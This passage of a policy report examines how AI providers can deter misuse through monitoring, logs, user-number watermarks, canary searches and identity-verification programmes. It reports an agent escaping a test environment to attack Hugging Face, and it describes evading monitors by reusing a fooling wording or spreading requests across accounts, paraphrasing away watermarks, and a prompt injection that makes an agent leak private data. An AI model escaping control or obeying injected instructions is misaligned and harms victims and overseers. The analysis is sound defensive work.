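| Harm ten times larger, and refusal lets 30% through | −90.0 | −22.8 | −30.0 |

Tracing is the best choice only in a middle range of harm. With the other starting numbers unchanged, a plain answer is best when the harm, H, is below about 8,000, because the burden of verification on honest users outweighs the harm it prevents. A traced answer is best between about 8,000 and 48,000, and a perfect refusal above that. Uplift has the same effect as harm, since the model multiplies the two. If the harm is ten times larger but the answer contributes only a tenth as much to it, the traced answer is still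 worth 4.2.

In the third row, weak tracing is worse than either refusing or answering without tracing. Honest users lose 2.8 per request, and the tracing prevents only about 1 of harm. At the starting level of harm, tracing has to prevent at least 28% of the harm to beat refusal that stops every malicious request. If refusal lets 30% of malicious requests through, weak tracing beats it, but answering without tracing beats both.

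In the last row, tracing beats refusing even though the harm is very large. With the starting values of d and i, tracing leaves 30% of the harm. A refusal that lets 30% of malicious requests through leaves just as much and gives honest users nothing, so tracing is better for any value of H. BioSecBench-Refusal found leaks of that size in tests. If every option has a negative value, though, the provider should consider whether to offer the capability at all.

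More capable models do not necessarily strengthen the case for refusal. Wybitul expects both the value of specialised knowledge to professionals and the risk of misuse to grow as models improve. If B and H both rise tenfold from the starting numbers, the traced answer is worth about 49, well above the value of a perfect refusal.

The model holds d fixed, but the people who could do the most harm may be the hardest to deter, so it probably overstates the benefit of tracing for very large harms. It also uses averages, while a provider may reasonably give extra weight to an irreversible catastrophe.

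### Catching a user before the work is done

The share of malicious users a provider stops in time depends heavily on how many requests their plans require. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research builds on this idea in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, written in January 2024 with contributions from Buck Shlegeris. He assumes that users will still be able to jailbreak models, and that aspiring bioterrorists would need the equivalent of many hours of advice, which means hundreds or even thousands of requests. The provider has to catch only one of those requests to ban the user and call the police.

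If monitoring catches each malicious request with probability m, independently of the others, the chance of catching the user at least once in n requests is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

In Greenblatt's example, m is only 5% and the user needs 100 requests, so the provider has a 99.4% chance of catching him. That chance falls to 79% with 30 requests, 40% with ten, and 5% with one.

He proposes removing biology from the main model's training data and offering it through a separate service that costs perhaps five times as much. Users would have to submit something like a passport. Several AI monitors would read the traffic, and human experts would review the most suspicious 0.1% of requests. The provider would permanently ban anyone caught seeking help with bioterrorism and report them to the FBI. To test the system, teams of biologists and AI specialists would try to get about 50 dangerous requests past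 it.

Human review is necessary because most flagged requests would come from honest people. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, a million requests would produce about 50 correct flags and 1,000 false ones. An honest researcher who made 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of having a stranger read at least one.

The plan fails if a few answers are enough to do serious harm. Greenblatt acknowledges that between one and 30 very good answers might be dangerous, though he doubts that they would help bioterrorists much. A reader commenting on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, argued that a model with superhuman skill might make real headway on a weapon in a handful of requests, and that such a model would also attract states. Someone accepted this in a reply but suggested that AI might already have transformed the world by then.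 The main exception they gave was narrow systems for designing drugs, viruses or proteins, where a person might screen every request. The objection has become stronger now that AI agents carry out whole tasks, because one request can replace a long exchange.

The calculation also assumes that each request is a separate chance to catch the user, but someone who finds a wording that fools the monitors can use it for all 100 requests. If one attacker in ten has such a wording, the provider will catch at most 90% of attackers. Greenblatt hopes that bans would leave attackers too few attempts to find such a wording, but they could practise on a copy of the system built from open-weight models.

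There is some evidence that monitors and models miss the same requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tests four monitoring models on harmful requests that another model had either refused or answered. In each of eight categories of harm, the four together caught the refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as the answered ones. The ratio for cyber requests was 1.18, though there were only 37 of them. A provider should therefore estimate i from requests its model answers, or it will overestimate how many users it stops.

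A ban is useful only if the user cannot come back. Someone who spreads 100 requests evenly over 20 accounts has a 77% chance of escaping notice on each account, and losing a few accounts hardly matters unless the provider can link them to the same person. The review also has to be fast, because a user who asks everything in one afternoon will have finished long before a week-long review ends. Greenblatt therefore suggests pausing accounts with many flagged requests.

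Stopping 99.4% of attackers is not enough if many people try. With 200 attackers, there is about a 70% chance that at least one completes all 100 requests. Greenblatt proposes treating a rise in attempts as a warning. For instance, the provider would shut the service down or make its monitoring much more reliable if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to make bioweapons with its models.

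With cybercrime, a provider could let some criminals succeed and still limit the total damage. Greenblatt argues that, unless models become massively superhuman, they will mainly make hacking cheaper, since thousands of people already do it for pay. He estimates that keeping the damage below $100 million might require limiting criminal requests to about 100,000, whereas a few hundred could be too many in biology. However, coding ability is part of the main model, so the provider cannot move it to a separate service, and may be unwilling to ask every customer for a passport.

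### Making misuse harder and making it riskier

Clarke, a criminologist, distinguishes measures that make a crime harder from measures that make the offender more likely to get caught. Locks and safes mainly increase the effort, while guards and surveillance cameras mainly increase the risk. A refusal increases the effort, because the offender has to rephrase the request or find another source. A log of who asked increases only the risk. Clarke notes that the categories overlap, since anything that delays an offender also gives others more time to catch him.

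Identity checks help both to prevent misuse and to punish it afterwards. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers could ask for government-issued ID, consult lists of known terrorists, look at a user's earlier requests and review a statement of intended use. Developers would then turn some people away at once and have the names of the others on file.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer can measure the added effort before release. The developer pays a team to get dangerous answers out of a protected model and records how long this takes. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them so and adds time to their total instead of enforcing the ban. A separate team works out how much time each ban should add by looking for ways around the identity check. The developer then compares the result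 with estimates of how long novices would be willing to spend on an attack. If the safeguards add three weeks of work and half the novices would give up after two, the added effort alone makes d at least one half for that group.

An identity check can also lead malicious users to exclude themselves. An honest user goes through with it if the answer is worth more to her than the cost c. A malicious user bears that cost and the expected sanction as well, so he goes through with it only if

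G > c + a·f

where G is what he would gain from the answer. The provider does not have to detect any lies for this to work. An intruder can lie about his reasons at no cost, but leaving his real name costs him more than it costs an honest user. Caller-ID has the same effect on telephone calls. It does not block anyone, yet Clarke reports that obscene and annoying calls fell by about 25% when New Jersey introduced it.

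Self-exclusion stops working if malicious users can pass the check under someone else's name, because their risk of conviction falls to almost nothing. The check then mainly turns away honest people who lack the right documents or do not want to share them. Wybitul proposes manual approval for researchers who cannot get the usual credentials, which would reduce q but give the provider more cases to judge.

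Some people who stay away will look for an answer elsewhere. Becker observed that cash has an obvious advantage over cheques in illegal deals because it leaves no record. Open-weight models have the same advantage for someone who wants to avoid a log. Clarke found that offenders shifted to other targets less often than critics expected. But his cases involved targets such as cars, shops and housing estates, and downloading another model may be much easier than finding another house to rob. If the other model's answer is just as good, u is close to zero.

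## How do logs, marks and identity checks tie an answer to a person?

A record of who asked is useful only if investigators can follow it from the harm back to a person. Suppose the intruder uses the AI's list of flaws to break into a company's computers and leaves a ransom note the AI also wrote. Investigators have to work out that he used an AI system, then find the session (the series of requests and answers in which he got help), the account used for it, and the person who used the account.

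| Step | What makes it possible | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From the harm to an AI output | Text, code or images that the offender leaves behind, perhaps with a watermark | He leaves nothing the AI wrote, or nobody suspects an AI |
| From the output to a session | A log that the provider can search | The provider has deleted the log or never kept one |
| From the session to an account | An account number next to each entry in the log | The account belongs to a reseller, or several people share it |
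| From the account to a person | An identity check | The name is false, or someone else was using the account |

A watermark that contains a user number lets the provider skip a step and go straight from the output to the account.

Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of the four works 80% of the time, independently of the others, investigators reach the right person 41% of the time. If the first three work 95% of the time and the identity check only 20%, they do so 17% of the time, and perfecting the first three would raise that only to 20%. The chance of conviction in Becker's formula is lower still, because prosecutors also have to convince a court.

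Even technically skilled victims can struggle with the first step, identifying the company responsible. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI separately noticed odd activity in its test. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI as the source. The companies learned what had happened only when their investigations connected.

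### What a log has to contain

Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider records the input, the output, the time, a session identifier and the account each time someone calls the model. Investigators need the output so they can match the log against whatever they found at the scene and judge how much the answer contributed to the harm. The input may show what the user wanted. The time narrows the search, and the session identifier links requests that make sense only as a series.

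A provider's log covers only what passes through the provider's systems. It can show that the intruder received a list of flaws, but not that he used it. If he runs an AI agent, its tools and surrounding software may all be on his computers, where the provider cannot see what they do or how they alter text before the model receives it.

One session often provides too little evidence. Chocron and colleagues note that a single operator may run many agents at once, and that one task can start several sessions. Someone who splits a harmful plan into 30 ordinary questions and spreads them evenly over ten accounts leaves only three in each account's log. To detect the plan, the provider has to look for similarities across accounts, such as shared payment details, network addresses, timing or closely related requests. These similarities are only leads, since a whole university may share a network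 address and a company may share a card.

Sometimes the record is also divided between providers. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. Each company would have seen only part of the operation in its own logs, however carefully it examined them.

### Finding the account behind an agent

An agent could run romance scams on hundreds of people at once, talking to each victim as an invented person. The AI provider would have the scammer's sessions in its logs but wouldn't know which they were among a huge number of innocent ones. To connect a victim's conversation to the scammer's sessions, Chocron and colleagues propose a four-step protocol that plants a distinctive signal, which they call a canary, in something the agent will read.

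1. **Place the signal.** A victim reports the agent to an authorised party, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. That party puts the signal into a reply to the agent, or into a file or web page that the agent is likely to open.
2. **Ask for a search.** The authorised party notes when the agent read the signal. It sends each participating provider a description of the signal and a narrow time window around that moment.
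3. **Search the logs.** The provider checks the sessions that were active in the window. It does not show the authorised party any unrelated sessions.
4. **Act on the matches.** The search produces a ranked list of sessions and their accounts. After a review, the provider can warn the operator or suspend the account, or give the authorities the account details through the proper legal process.

The simplest signal is an unusual string of characters, such as an invented reference number in a message to customer support. This works well if the operator isn't trying to hide, as when the agent is doing harm by mistake. The researchers recovered every reference code they put into a conversation and every random identifier they put into a test web server's responses.

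A hostile operator can use software to reword everything before the model receives it, which destroys any signal that relies on an exact string. In such cases, the signal is a combination of properties that should survive rewording, such as a caller's mood, topic and manner of speaking. These properties are individually common but rarely occur together within a short window. The authorised party secretly picks a few from a longer list, and the provider counts a session as a match if it contains enough of them. The researchers' list for conversations has 30 properties, so picking five gives 142,506 possible combinations.

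The table gives the results with five secret properties. A match required at least three of them in conversations and at least four in the other two settings. In the "targeted rewriting" test, the operator knew the full list of properties and rewrote any he found, but did not know which five were in use.

| Agent's activity | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions matched by mistake |
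|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Reading web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The error rate in the last column applies to every session in the window, so even a low rate can produce many false matches. If 10,000 conversations are active, a rate of 1.5% produces 150 false matches alongside the right one. Requiring a session to contain six of nine secret properties lowers the rate to 0.2%, or 20 false matches, but the search then finds only 79% of marked conversations. If a million conversations are active, even this stricter setting produces 2,000 false matches. Repeating the procedure with a new signal would greatly reduce that number. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, only about four innocent sessions in a million would match twice, while the right one would do so 62% of the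 time. Real errors are probably not independent, since a conversation that happens to contain many of the properties once is likely to do so again.

The results come from experiments, not a provider's real logs. An AI model wrote the conversations, and the error rate for hacking is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. In the web and hacking tests, the marked material was also longer than the unmarked material, which may have made it easier to detect.

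The amount of computation a search needs depends on how many sessions were active in the window, and hardly at all on the size of the whole log. Searching for an exact string takes little computation. To search by meaning, the provider has to run a small classifier over every session in the window, or briefly keep some of the model's internal data for each one. The authorised party also has work to do, particularly if it cannot contact the agent directly and has to guess where the agent will go next. If the agent never reads the signal, the search finds nothing.

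Hiding from the search also has drawbacks. In the hacking exercises, a filter for planted strings cut the agent's success rate from 46% to 9%, because it also damaged information the agent needed. An operator who instead discarded every conversation containing six or more of the listed properties would have lost 84% of ordinary conversations.

The protocol covers only models that run on a provider's servers. This includes open-weight models that a company hosts for its customers, but not those that people run on their own computers. It also requires an agent that is still reading new material. If the intruder saved his list of flaws last month and now works through it by hand, there is no agent to read a planted signal.

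### How a watermark can carry a user number

With a watermark, the provider instead puts a signal into the model's output. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives each candidate a probability and draws one at random. Often several candidates would do equally well, and a watermark uses the choice among them to carry the signal.

*Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way to watermark text. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" of tokens, and the system slightly raises their probability before choosing the next token. The list changes as the text goes on, so a reader notices nothing, but someone with the key can reconstruct each list and count the green tokens. If each list contains a quarter of the vocabulary, an ordinary text of 200 tokens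 would contain about 50 green ones, with a standard deviation of about six. A text with 100 would be about eight standard deviations above that, which almost never happens by chance.

A simple watermark shows only that the text came from the system. To show which user requested the text, the watermark has to contain a number assigned to that user. Each bit, a 0 or a 1, doubles how many users the number can distinguish, so 20 bits are enough for about a million users and 30 bits for about a billion. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024), in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users*, build such a number out of simple watermarks. They assign two secret keys to each position in the number, one for 0 and one for 1, and mark the text with the keys that match the user's number. The detector recovers the number by checking which key was used at each position. A million users therefore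 require 40 keys instead of one each.

Cohen and colleagues also define exactly what it means to trace a text. Their scheme has four algorithms:

- KeyGen creates the secret key.
- Wat takes a user u and a prompt Q and produces a marked text T.
- Detect takes a text and returns yes or no.
- Trace takes a text and returns a set S of accused users, which may be empty.

Suppose that a group C of at most c users, each with their own account, put together a text from the answers they received, perhaps with some edits. Tracing fails if

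S = ∅ or S ⊄ C

which means that Trace accuses nobody, or accuses at least one person outside the group. The scheme counts as robust if the probability of failure is negligible against any attack that a realistic amount of computing allows, as long as the text still contains enough of the model's output. Trace doesn't have to find the whole group, because its members could always use only one person's answers, and then nothing in the text would point to the others. The length of text required grows a little faster than the square of the number of colluders, but only with the logarithm of the number of users. Large groups are therefore a much bigger problem than large services.

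The definition treats false positives and missed detections as equally bad. Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, consider false positives far more serious because an innocent user may lose an account or be accused of cheating.

### How well user numbers survive

*PURA* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) hides a user's number in text without favouring any words. To draw a token, a computer picks a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up which token it corresponds to. PURA shifts this random number by an amount that depends on the user's number. The shifted number is just as random, so each token keeps its normal probability. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise PURA's texts, and it was right 50.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

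PURA embedded 36 bits in 200 tokens, and its detector recovered all 36 from 91.7% of unedited texts when it used a smaller related model to the one that wrote them. Using the same model raised this to 97.2%. The best earlier method that also leaves the probabilities unchanged reached 28.9%.

Paraphrasing does much more damage. In a test without error correction, the detector recovered the whole 18-bit number from 37.8% of texts rewritten by an ordinary paraphrasing program, and from 9–23% of texts after more targeted rewriting. One wrong bit is enough to point to a different user. If the detector reads each of 20 bits correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it gets the whole number right 82% of the time. At 90% per bit, this falls to 12%. Longer texts help because they repeat each bit more often. At 5,000 tokens, PURA's accuracy per bit was above 98% under all four targeted attacks.

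*Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) focuses mainly on false positives. Some systems use error correction to turn a damaged number into the nearest valid one, but every text has a nearest valid number, even if no AI wrote it. When the researchers reproduced one such system, it flagged more than 90% of unmarked texts. Their own method, BREW, divides the text into blocks and uses a vote across them to find the most likely number. It then works out what each block should contain if that number is right, and accepts the number only if enough blocks match.

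BREW detected 96.5% of marked 200-token texts after a tenth of the words were replaced with synonyms, and wrongly flagged 2% of unmarked texts. With a weaker mark and synonyms that made the text longer, it detected 71% and wrongly flagged 11%. Its standard message is 6 bits, enough to tell 64 users apart. Telling more users apart would need more text, but 6 bits could still narrow a search from a million accounts to about 16,000.

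Images can also carry a user number. *TRACEMARK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) marks a picture before an AI system edits it, and trains the mark to survive the edit. On average, its detector picked the right person out of 500 users 87.5% of the time. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so accuracy may be lower on pictures from other sources. The detector always returns a registered user, even for an image without a mark, so a provider would need a rule for rejecting weak matches before accusing anyone.

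### How often a mark accuses the wrong person

Even with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, a provider that runs the detector over 10 million innocent texts will flag about 100 of them, each with the ID number of a user who had nothing to do with the text.

| False-positive rate | Innocent texts flagged among 10 million |
|---|---|
| 2%, BREW's rate in the synonym test | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
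| 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 1 in a million | 10 |

The danger is greatest when someone searches a large collection of texts for suspects. Suppose the 10 million innocent texts are mixed with 50 that fraudsters produced with the AI system, and the detector traces 90% of those. The search would produce 45 correct accusations and 100 false ones, so more than two thirds of the accused would be innocent. If the police test a single ransom note, the chance of a false match is only 1 in 100,000. A mark is therefore much better evidence when investigators already connect the text with a crime than when the detector picked it out.

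The number of users also matters, because each one is another chance for an accidental match. If p is the probability that an innocent text matches one particular user, and there are M users, Fernandez and colleagues give the probability that it matches at least one of them as

1 − (1 − p)ᴹ

With a million users and a p of one in a billion, the overall false-positive rate is about 1 in 1,000. To lower it to 1 in 100,000, the provider has to set p at one in 100 billion, and a test that strict misses more of the texts it should catch. Fernandez and colleagues tested the green-list method on texts of about 150 tokens with 10,000 users. It identified the right user 68% of the time at an overall false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and 55% of the time at a rate of 1 in a million.

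Fu and Russell found that with an older method, false positives rose from 17.8% with 20 user numbers to 29.5% with 2,000. They suggest using some tokens only to show that a text is marked and the rest to encode the user number. False positives then no longer rose with the number of users, but they stayed between 9.5% and 17.3%, which is far too high to justify accusing anyone. With a different watermark, the same change reduced false positives from 12.0% to 1.8%, and to 1.4% when the detector checked both sets of tokens.

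A provider also shouldn't trust a detector's calculated error rate before testing it. Fernandez and colleagues ran detectors over 100,000 Wikipedia texts with ten different keys, and the usual statistical test flagged far more of them than it should have. One cause was repetition. An unmarked article about a genus of insects contained so many repeated tokens that the calculated odds of a chance match were 1 in 10²¹. When the researchers used a more exact test and counted each repeated sequence only once, the measured error rates matched the calculated ones, with one small exception.

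The provider can protect innocent users from false matches in two fairly simple ways. The first is to leave most of the possible numbers unassigned. PURA's 36 bits allow about 69 billion numbers. If a service has a million accounts and the bits it reads from an unmarked text are effectively random, they will match a real account only about once in 69,000 texts. The second is to check the matched account's log. If the account never received anything like the text, the match was almost certainly false.

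This second check works only if the provider, not the customer, holds the log, and only until the log is deleted, which may be after 30 days at Anthropic. A provider with a complete log could also search it for the text directly, without a watermark, so a mark is most useful when the log is too large for that. After the provider deletes the log, the mark may still point to an account, but the provider will have nothing to confirm it with.

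### Answers that a watermark cannot trace

A watermark can only be added where the model has a choice of words, and some answers don't allow one. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the text of the Gettysburg Address. The only correct answer is identical to every other copy of the speech, so a detector that flagged it would have to flag those copies too. The same is true of a temperature, a dose or the name of a chemical.

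Short answers are hard to mark even when they leave some choice of words. PURA's main tests used 200 tokens to hold between 12 and 36 bits, and a ten-word answer has far less room. Some systems leave predictable words unmarked. *CORE-BREW* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026), a successor to BREW, does so because forcing a mark onto them would make the text worse. The limit also applies to agents' actions. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) hides a watermark in an agent's choice of actions, and proves that a decision with only one possible outcome adds nothing to the signal.

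The intruder's list of flaws has both problems. Much of it is file names, line numbers and technical terms that any correct list would contain. He also has no reason to publish it, so the company he breaks into finds traces of what he did but not the text he worked from. Likewise, when a person learns a laboratory technique from an AI system, the marked answer stays on their own screen.

Watermarks are best suited to cases where people do harm with the output itself, such as fake news articles, long scam conversations or doctored pictures. When a dual-use request is about software flaws or viruses, the danger usually lies in what the user learns, so the provider has to rely mainly on its logs and on knowing who its users are.

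### What an identity check proves

Investigators can use logs and watermarks to trace an answer to an account. Whether they can then identify the person behind it depends on what the provider checked when someone opened the account. Four common checks prove quite different things.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Someone was able to pay with a working card | Whether the user is the cardholder, and whether the card's issuer knows who that is |
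| Identity document with a live selfie | A person who resembles the photo on an apparently genuine document took part in the check | What the person does for a living, and why they want the answer |
| Business registration | An organisation with this name is on an official register | Whether the applicant acts for it, and which employee sends each request |
| Voucher from an institution | A known institution confirms that this person works there in a certain role | How carefully the institution checked, and what the person intends |

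A payment card is the easiest identity check, since paying customers already provide one. But the provider may learn little more than that the payment worked, and the police then have to ask the card issuer for a name. If the card was stolen, they will get the name of its owner instead of the person who used it.

An identity document with a live selfie is the best of the four for finding a particular individual. OpenAI's identity check relies on such a document. The selfie is meant to stop people from using someone else's document. Forged documents and artificial faces can defeat weak versions of the check, and even a perfect version wouldn't show why the person is asking, since the maintainer and the intruder could both pass it under their real names.

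Business registration identifies an organisation that investigators can question and victims can sue, and it may have more money than a lone hacker. Registration proves little about what the organisation does, because in many places anyone can register a company quickly and cheaply. If hundreds of employees share one account, the provider also needs the company's own records to find out who made a request.

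Only the voucher gives much evidence that someone has a legitimate use for the answer. A university that confirms a virologist works in its laboratory also risks its reputation if it is careless. However, a voucher doesn't screen out malicious insiders, and an independent software maintainer may have no institution to ask. An identity document is better for finding a person afterwards, so a provider worried about serious harm has good reason to ask for one as well as a voucher.

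All four checks usually happen once, when the user signs up. They show who opened the account, but someone else may have sent a later request, because people share passwords and criminals steal or buy accounts that have already passed a check. A provider can reduce this risk by asking for a new selfie or another proof of identity before it answers an especially sensitive request, though this makes more trouble for honest users.

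The account may also belong to a reseller, a company that buys access to an AI system and sells it under its own name. The provider's log then identifies the reseller, and only the reseller knows which customer made the request. Gao and colleagues warn that a reseller can alter the record of what an agent did, because it stores that record itself for billing.

Finally, the account's owner may have meant no harm. Chocron and colleagues describe an agent that reads a web page with hidden instructions and starts sending private data to an attacker. The log, the account and the name would all be correct, but they would identify the victim of the attack. The provider can discover this only by reading what the agent received before it acted, which is a good reason to keep inputs as well as outputs.

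## Who gets answers that other users are refused?

A provider that can check who its users are has to decide which answers each check unlocks. Wybitul proposes that experts sort a field's knowledge into categories by risk and attach a form of verification to each. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The identity check costs under $2, paid once, because providers could use a commercial service or ORCID, a register of researchers.

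The categories have to be finer than those in existing official lists, which mostly name whole organisms or chemicals. Working with a dangerous pathogen involves obtaining it, growing it, purifying it and operating special equipment, and experts would rate the knowledge for each step separately. Wybitul is encouraged by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which already lists the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. He admits that some harmful projects may require only knowledge that harmless projects also require. Finer categories would not help in those cases, and safety would depend entirely on how well the check keeps attackers out.

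The system also has to recognise which category an answer belongs to. A separate classifier has to work fast, so it is sometimes less capable than the model it checks, and attackers can exploit that gap in capability. Wybitul proposes instead storing each sensitive subject in its own module inside the model. When a question activates the virology module, the system checks whether the user has permission and stops the answer if not. An attacker who kept the module inactive would avoid the check but would also lose access to the model's knowledge of virology. Wybitul describes this idea as entirely theoretical.

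### Can optional verification leave honest users worse off?

Wybitul calls verification a strict improvement where it replaces a refusal, and for a single request he is right. The argument is weaker for a whole service over time, because the provider also decides which requests to refuse from unverified users. Once professionals can get answers through verification, the provider loses less by refusing more requests from everyone else.

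In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, a post on his German IT security blog, Van de Meer (2026) reports that he was using Anthropic's coding tool in September when Claude Opus 5.5 broke off an answer and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. According to the notice, Opus 5.5 had stronger safeguards because it was more capable, and users might be meeting them for the first time on an Opus model. He went through an identity check the same day and got access. He lost nothing compared with Opus 4.8, but an Opus 5.5 that simply answered would have spared him the delay and the identity check. The right baseline is hard to determine because nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the company would have released that more permissive version without a verification programme.

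Other people also bear the risk when a malicious user passes the check. In the earlier model, a traced answer did worse than a perfect refusal once the harm was ten times larger. To break even at that level, verification and monitoring together would have to prevent about 93% of the harm, so Wybitul's claim depends on a very strict check.

Honest users without access can also lose out to competitors who have it. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its restricted Mythos Preview model. A security firm that Anthropic turns away gets the same answers as before, but it may lose clients to a rival that can now find more flaws.

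Wybitul separately considers asking for verification on questions that providers now answer freely. He imagines a system so badly calibrated that it asks for verification on every question about pathogens, and estimates from Anthropic's data on how people use Claude that this would affect only 0.85% of queries. By comparison, he cites a set of safety classifiers that wrongly refuse about 0.5% of queries. The burden would fall almost entirely on biologists, clinicians and students, but they would only have to verify once, whereas a faulty classifier can refuse the same person every day. The 0.85% estimate is a poor guide to cybersecurity, where a check that caught every question about code would affect far more people.

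### Letting institutions vouch for scientists

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose that research institutions do most of the checking of people who use biological design tools, which predict the structure of proteins or design new ones. No software can reliably tell whether a newly designed protein would be harmful, and comparing it with known pathogens misses anything truly new. They conclude that the company hosting such a tool should focus less on assessing each design and more on deciding whether to trust the user.

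A scientist would apply through her university, hospital or company, which would confirm her identity, role and the purpose of her work. The host would decide which institutions to trust, and demand more of them for a model that designs whole genomes than for a small protein model. It would also turn away anyone on US government sanctions or terrorism lists, and anyone convicted under laws against biological weapons.

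After that, software would compare her designs with known pathogens and look for unusual patterns over time. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher developing an influenza vaccine who generates sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system would flag them, and a reviewer would see that they fit her stated purpose. The same sequences from someone who had said he was studying mitochondrial genomes would lead to a closer investigation. A person, not the software, would decide whether to suspend access.

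Monitors can compare a request with the user's stated purpose, whereas a government ID gives them nothing to compare it with. This check will not expose an insider with a plausible cover story, since someone who wants to make influenza more dangerous can say that he is working on a vaccine. The plan therefore depends on institutions knowing their own staff. To give them a reason to be careful, hosts could cut off any institution that repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tool. Hosts would also share a list of excluded users, so that nobody on it could move to another host. An innocent researcher on the list would lose access to every host that shared it.

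Scientists without an employer could ask an institution to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues treat an institution's refusal as a further sign of risk, but a university may refuse simply because it has little to gain from a stranger's project and could lose its own access. Feldman and colleagues also argue that people outside institutions have little need for tools that could design a pandemic virus, because using a design takes a laboratory. This argument is fairly convincing for biology but doesn't apply to software, where the maintainer may need only a laptop. They modeled their framework on banks' checks against money laundering, and their paper does not report a trial of it.

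### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic ran two access programmes for security work from April to October 2026. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations the Mythos models, and an earlier verification programme let vetted teams use Opus and Sonnet with fewer blocks. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a single programme covering both. The company said its generally available models block most cyber work to limit what malicious users can do, but that defenders need the strongest tools.

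Anthropic's help page for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, describes three tiers. All three include the newest Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and higher tiers permit riskier work with them.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming that a suspected flaw is real | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |
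| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, at present longer | None |

For Defense Access, individuals must show a government-issued photo ID and describe their security work, and they may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. They have to confirm that they use multi-factor login and that they replace the keys their software uses to access the model at least every seven days. From 15 December, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys.

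Red Team Access requires evidence that attacking systems is the applicant's real job. A testing firm can, for example, cite a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A company with its own team must show that it runs a serious security programme, name the team's leader, and provide evidence such as a professional certificate or a redacted test report. Applicants must also confirm that they run background checks. For Specialized Access, applicants explain which authorised tests they cannot do in the tier below, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

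Most approved users accept closer monitoring in return for fewer blocks. Users in the programme have to let Anthropic retain their data. The main exception is that organisations that already have an exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can use the programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. By default, people review the automated safety flags that approved users trigger. Amazon's Bedrock service does not support these human reviews, so only organisations with an exemption can use the programme there.

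Some activities stay off limits in every tier: mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and anything the user says is meant to do harm. The last rule hardly affects honest users, but it stops malicious users only if they state their intent.

The maintainer can make her original request for a list of flaws without going through the programme's identity check. *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that generally available models can still look for vulnerabilities in source code the user owns. The intruder can probably get a list this way too. The identity check matters when either of them wants a working exploit to prove that a flaw is real. The maintainer can apply for Defense Access under her own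 name, while the intruder has to risk giving his or use someone else's.

Anthropic can verify an organisation's identity much more easily than its permission to attack a particular system, which is what distinguishes a penetration test from a break-in. Companies testing their own systems confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance. In practice, Anthropic relies largely on a promise that the organisation has permission. If a victim complains later, that promise and the log together would be good evidence.

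### OpenAI's programme, from Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began its trial of trusted access in February with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It offered more permissive models by invitation, but even trusted users could not use them for data theft, malware or unauthorised testing. Daybreak, the wider security programme that now includes trusted access, followed in May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026). In August OpenAI divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for ordinary defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating attacks. Daybreak Red is for authorised research on how to carry out attacks, and includes models that OpenAI trained for the purpose.

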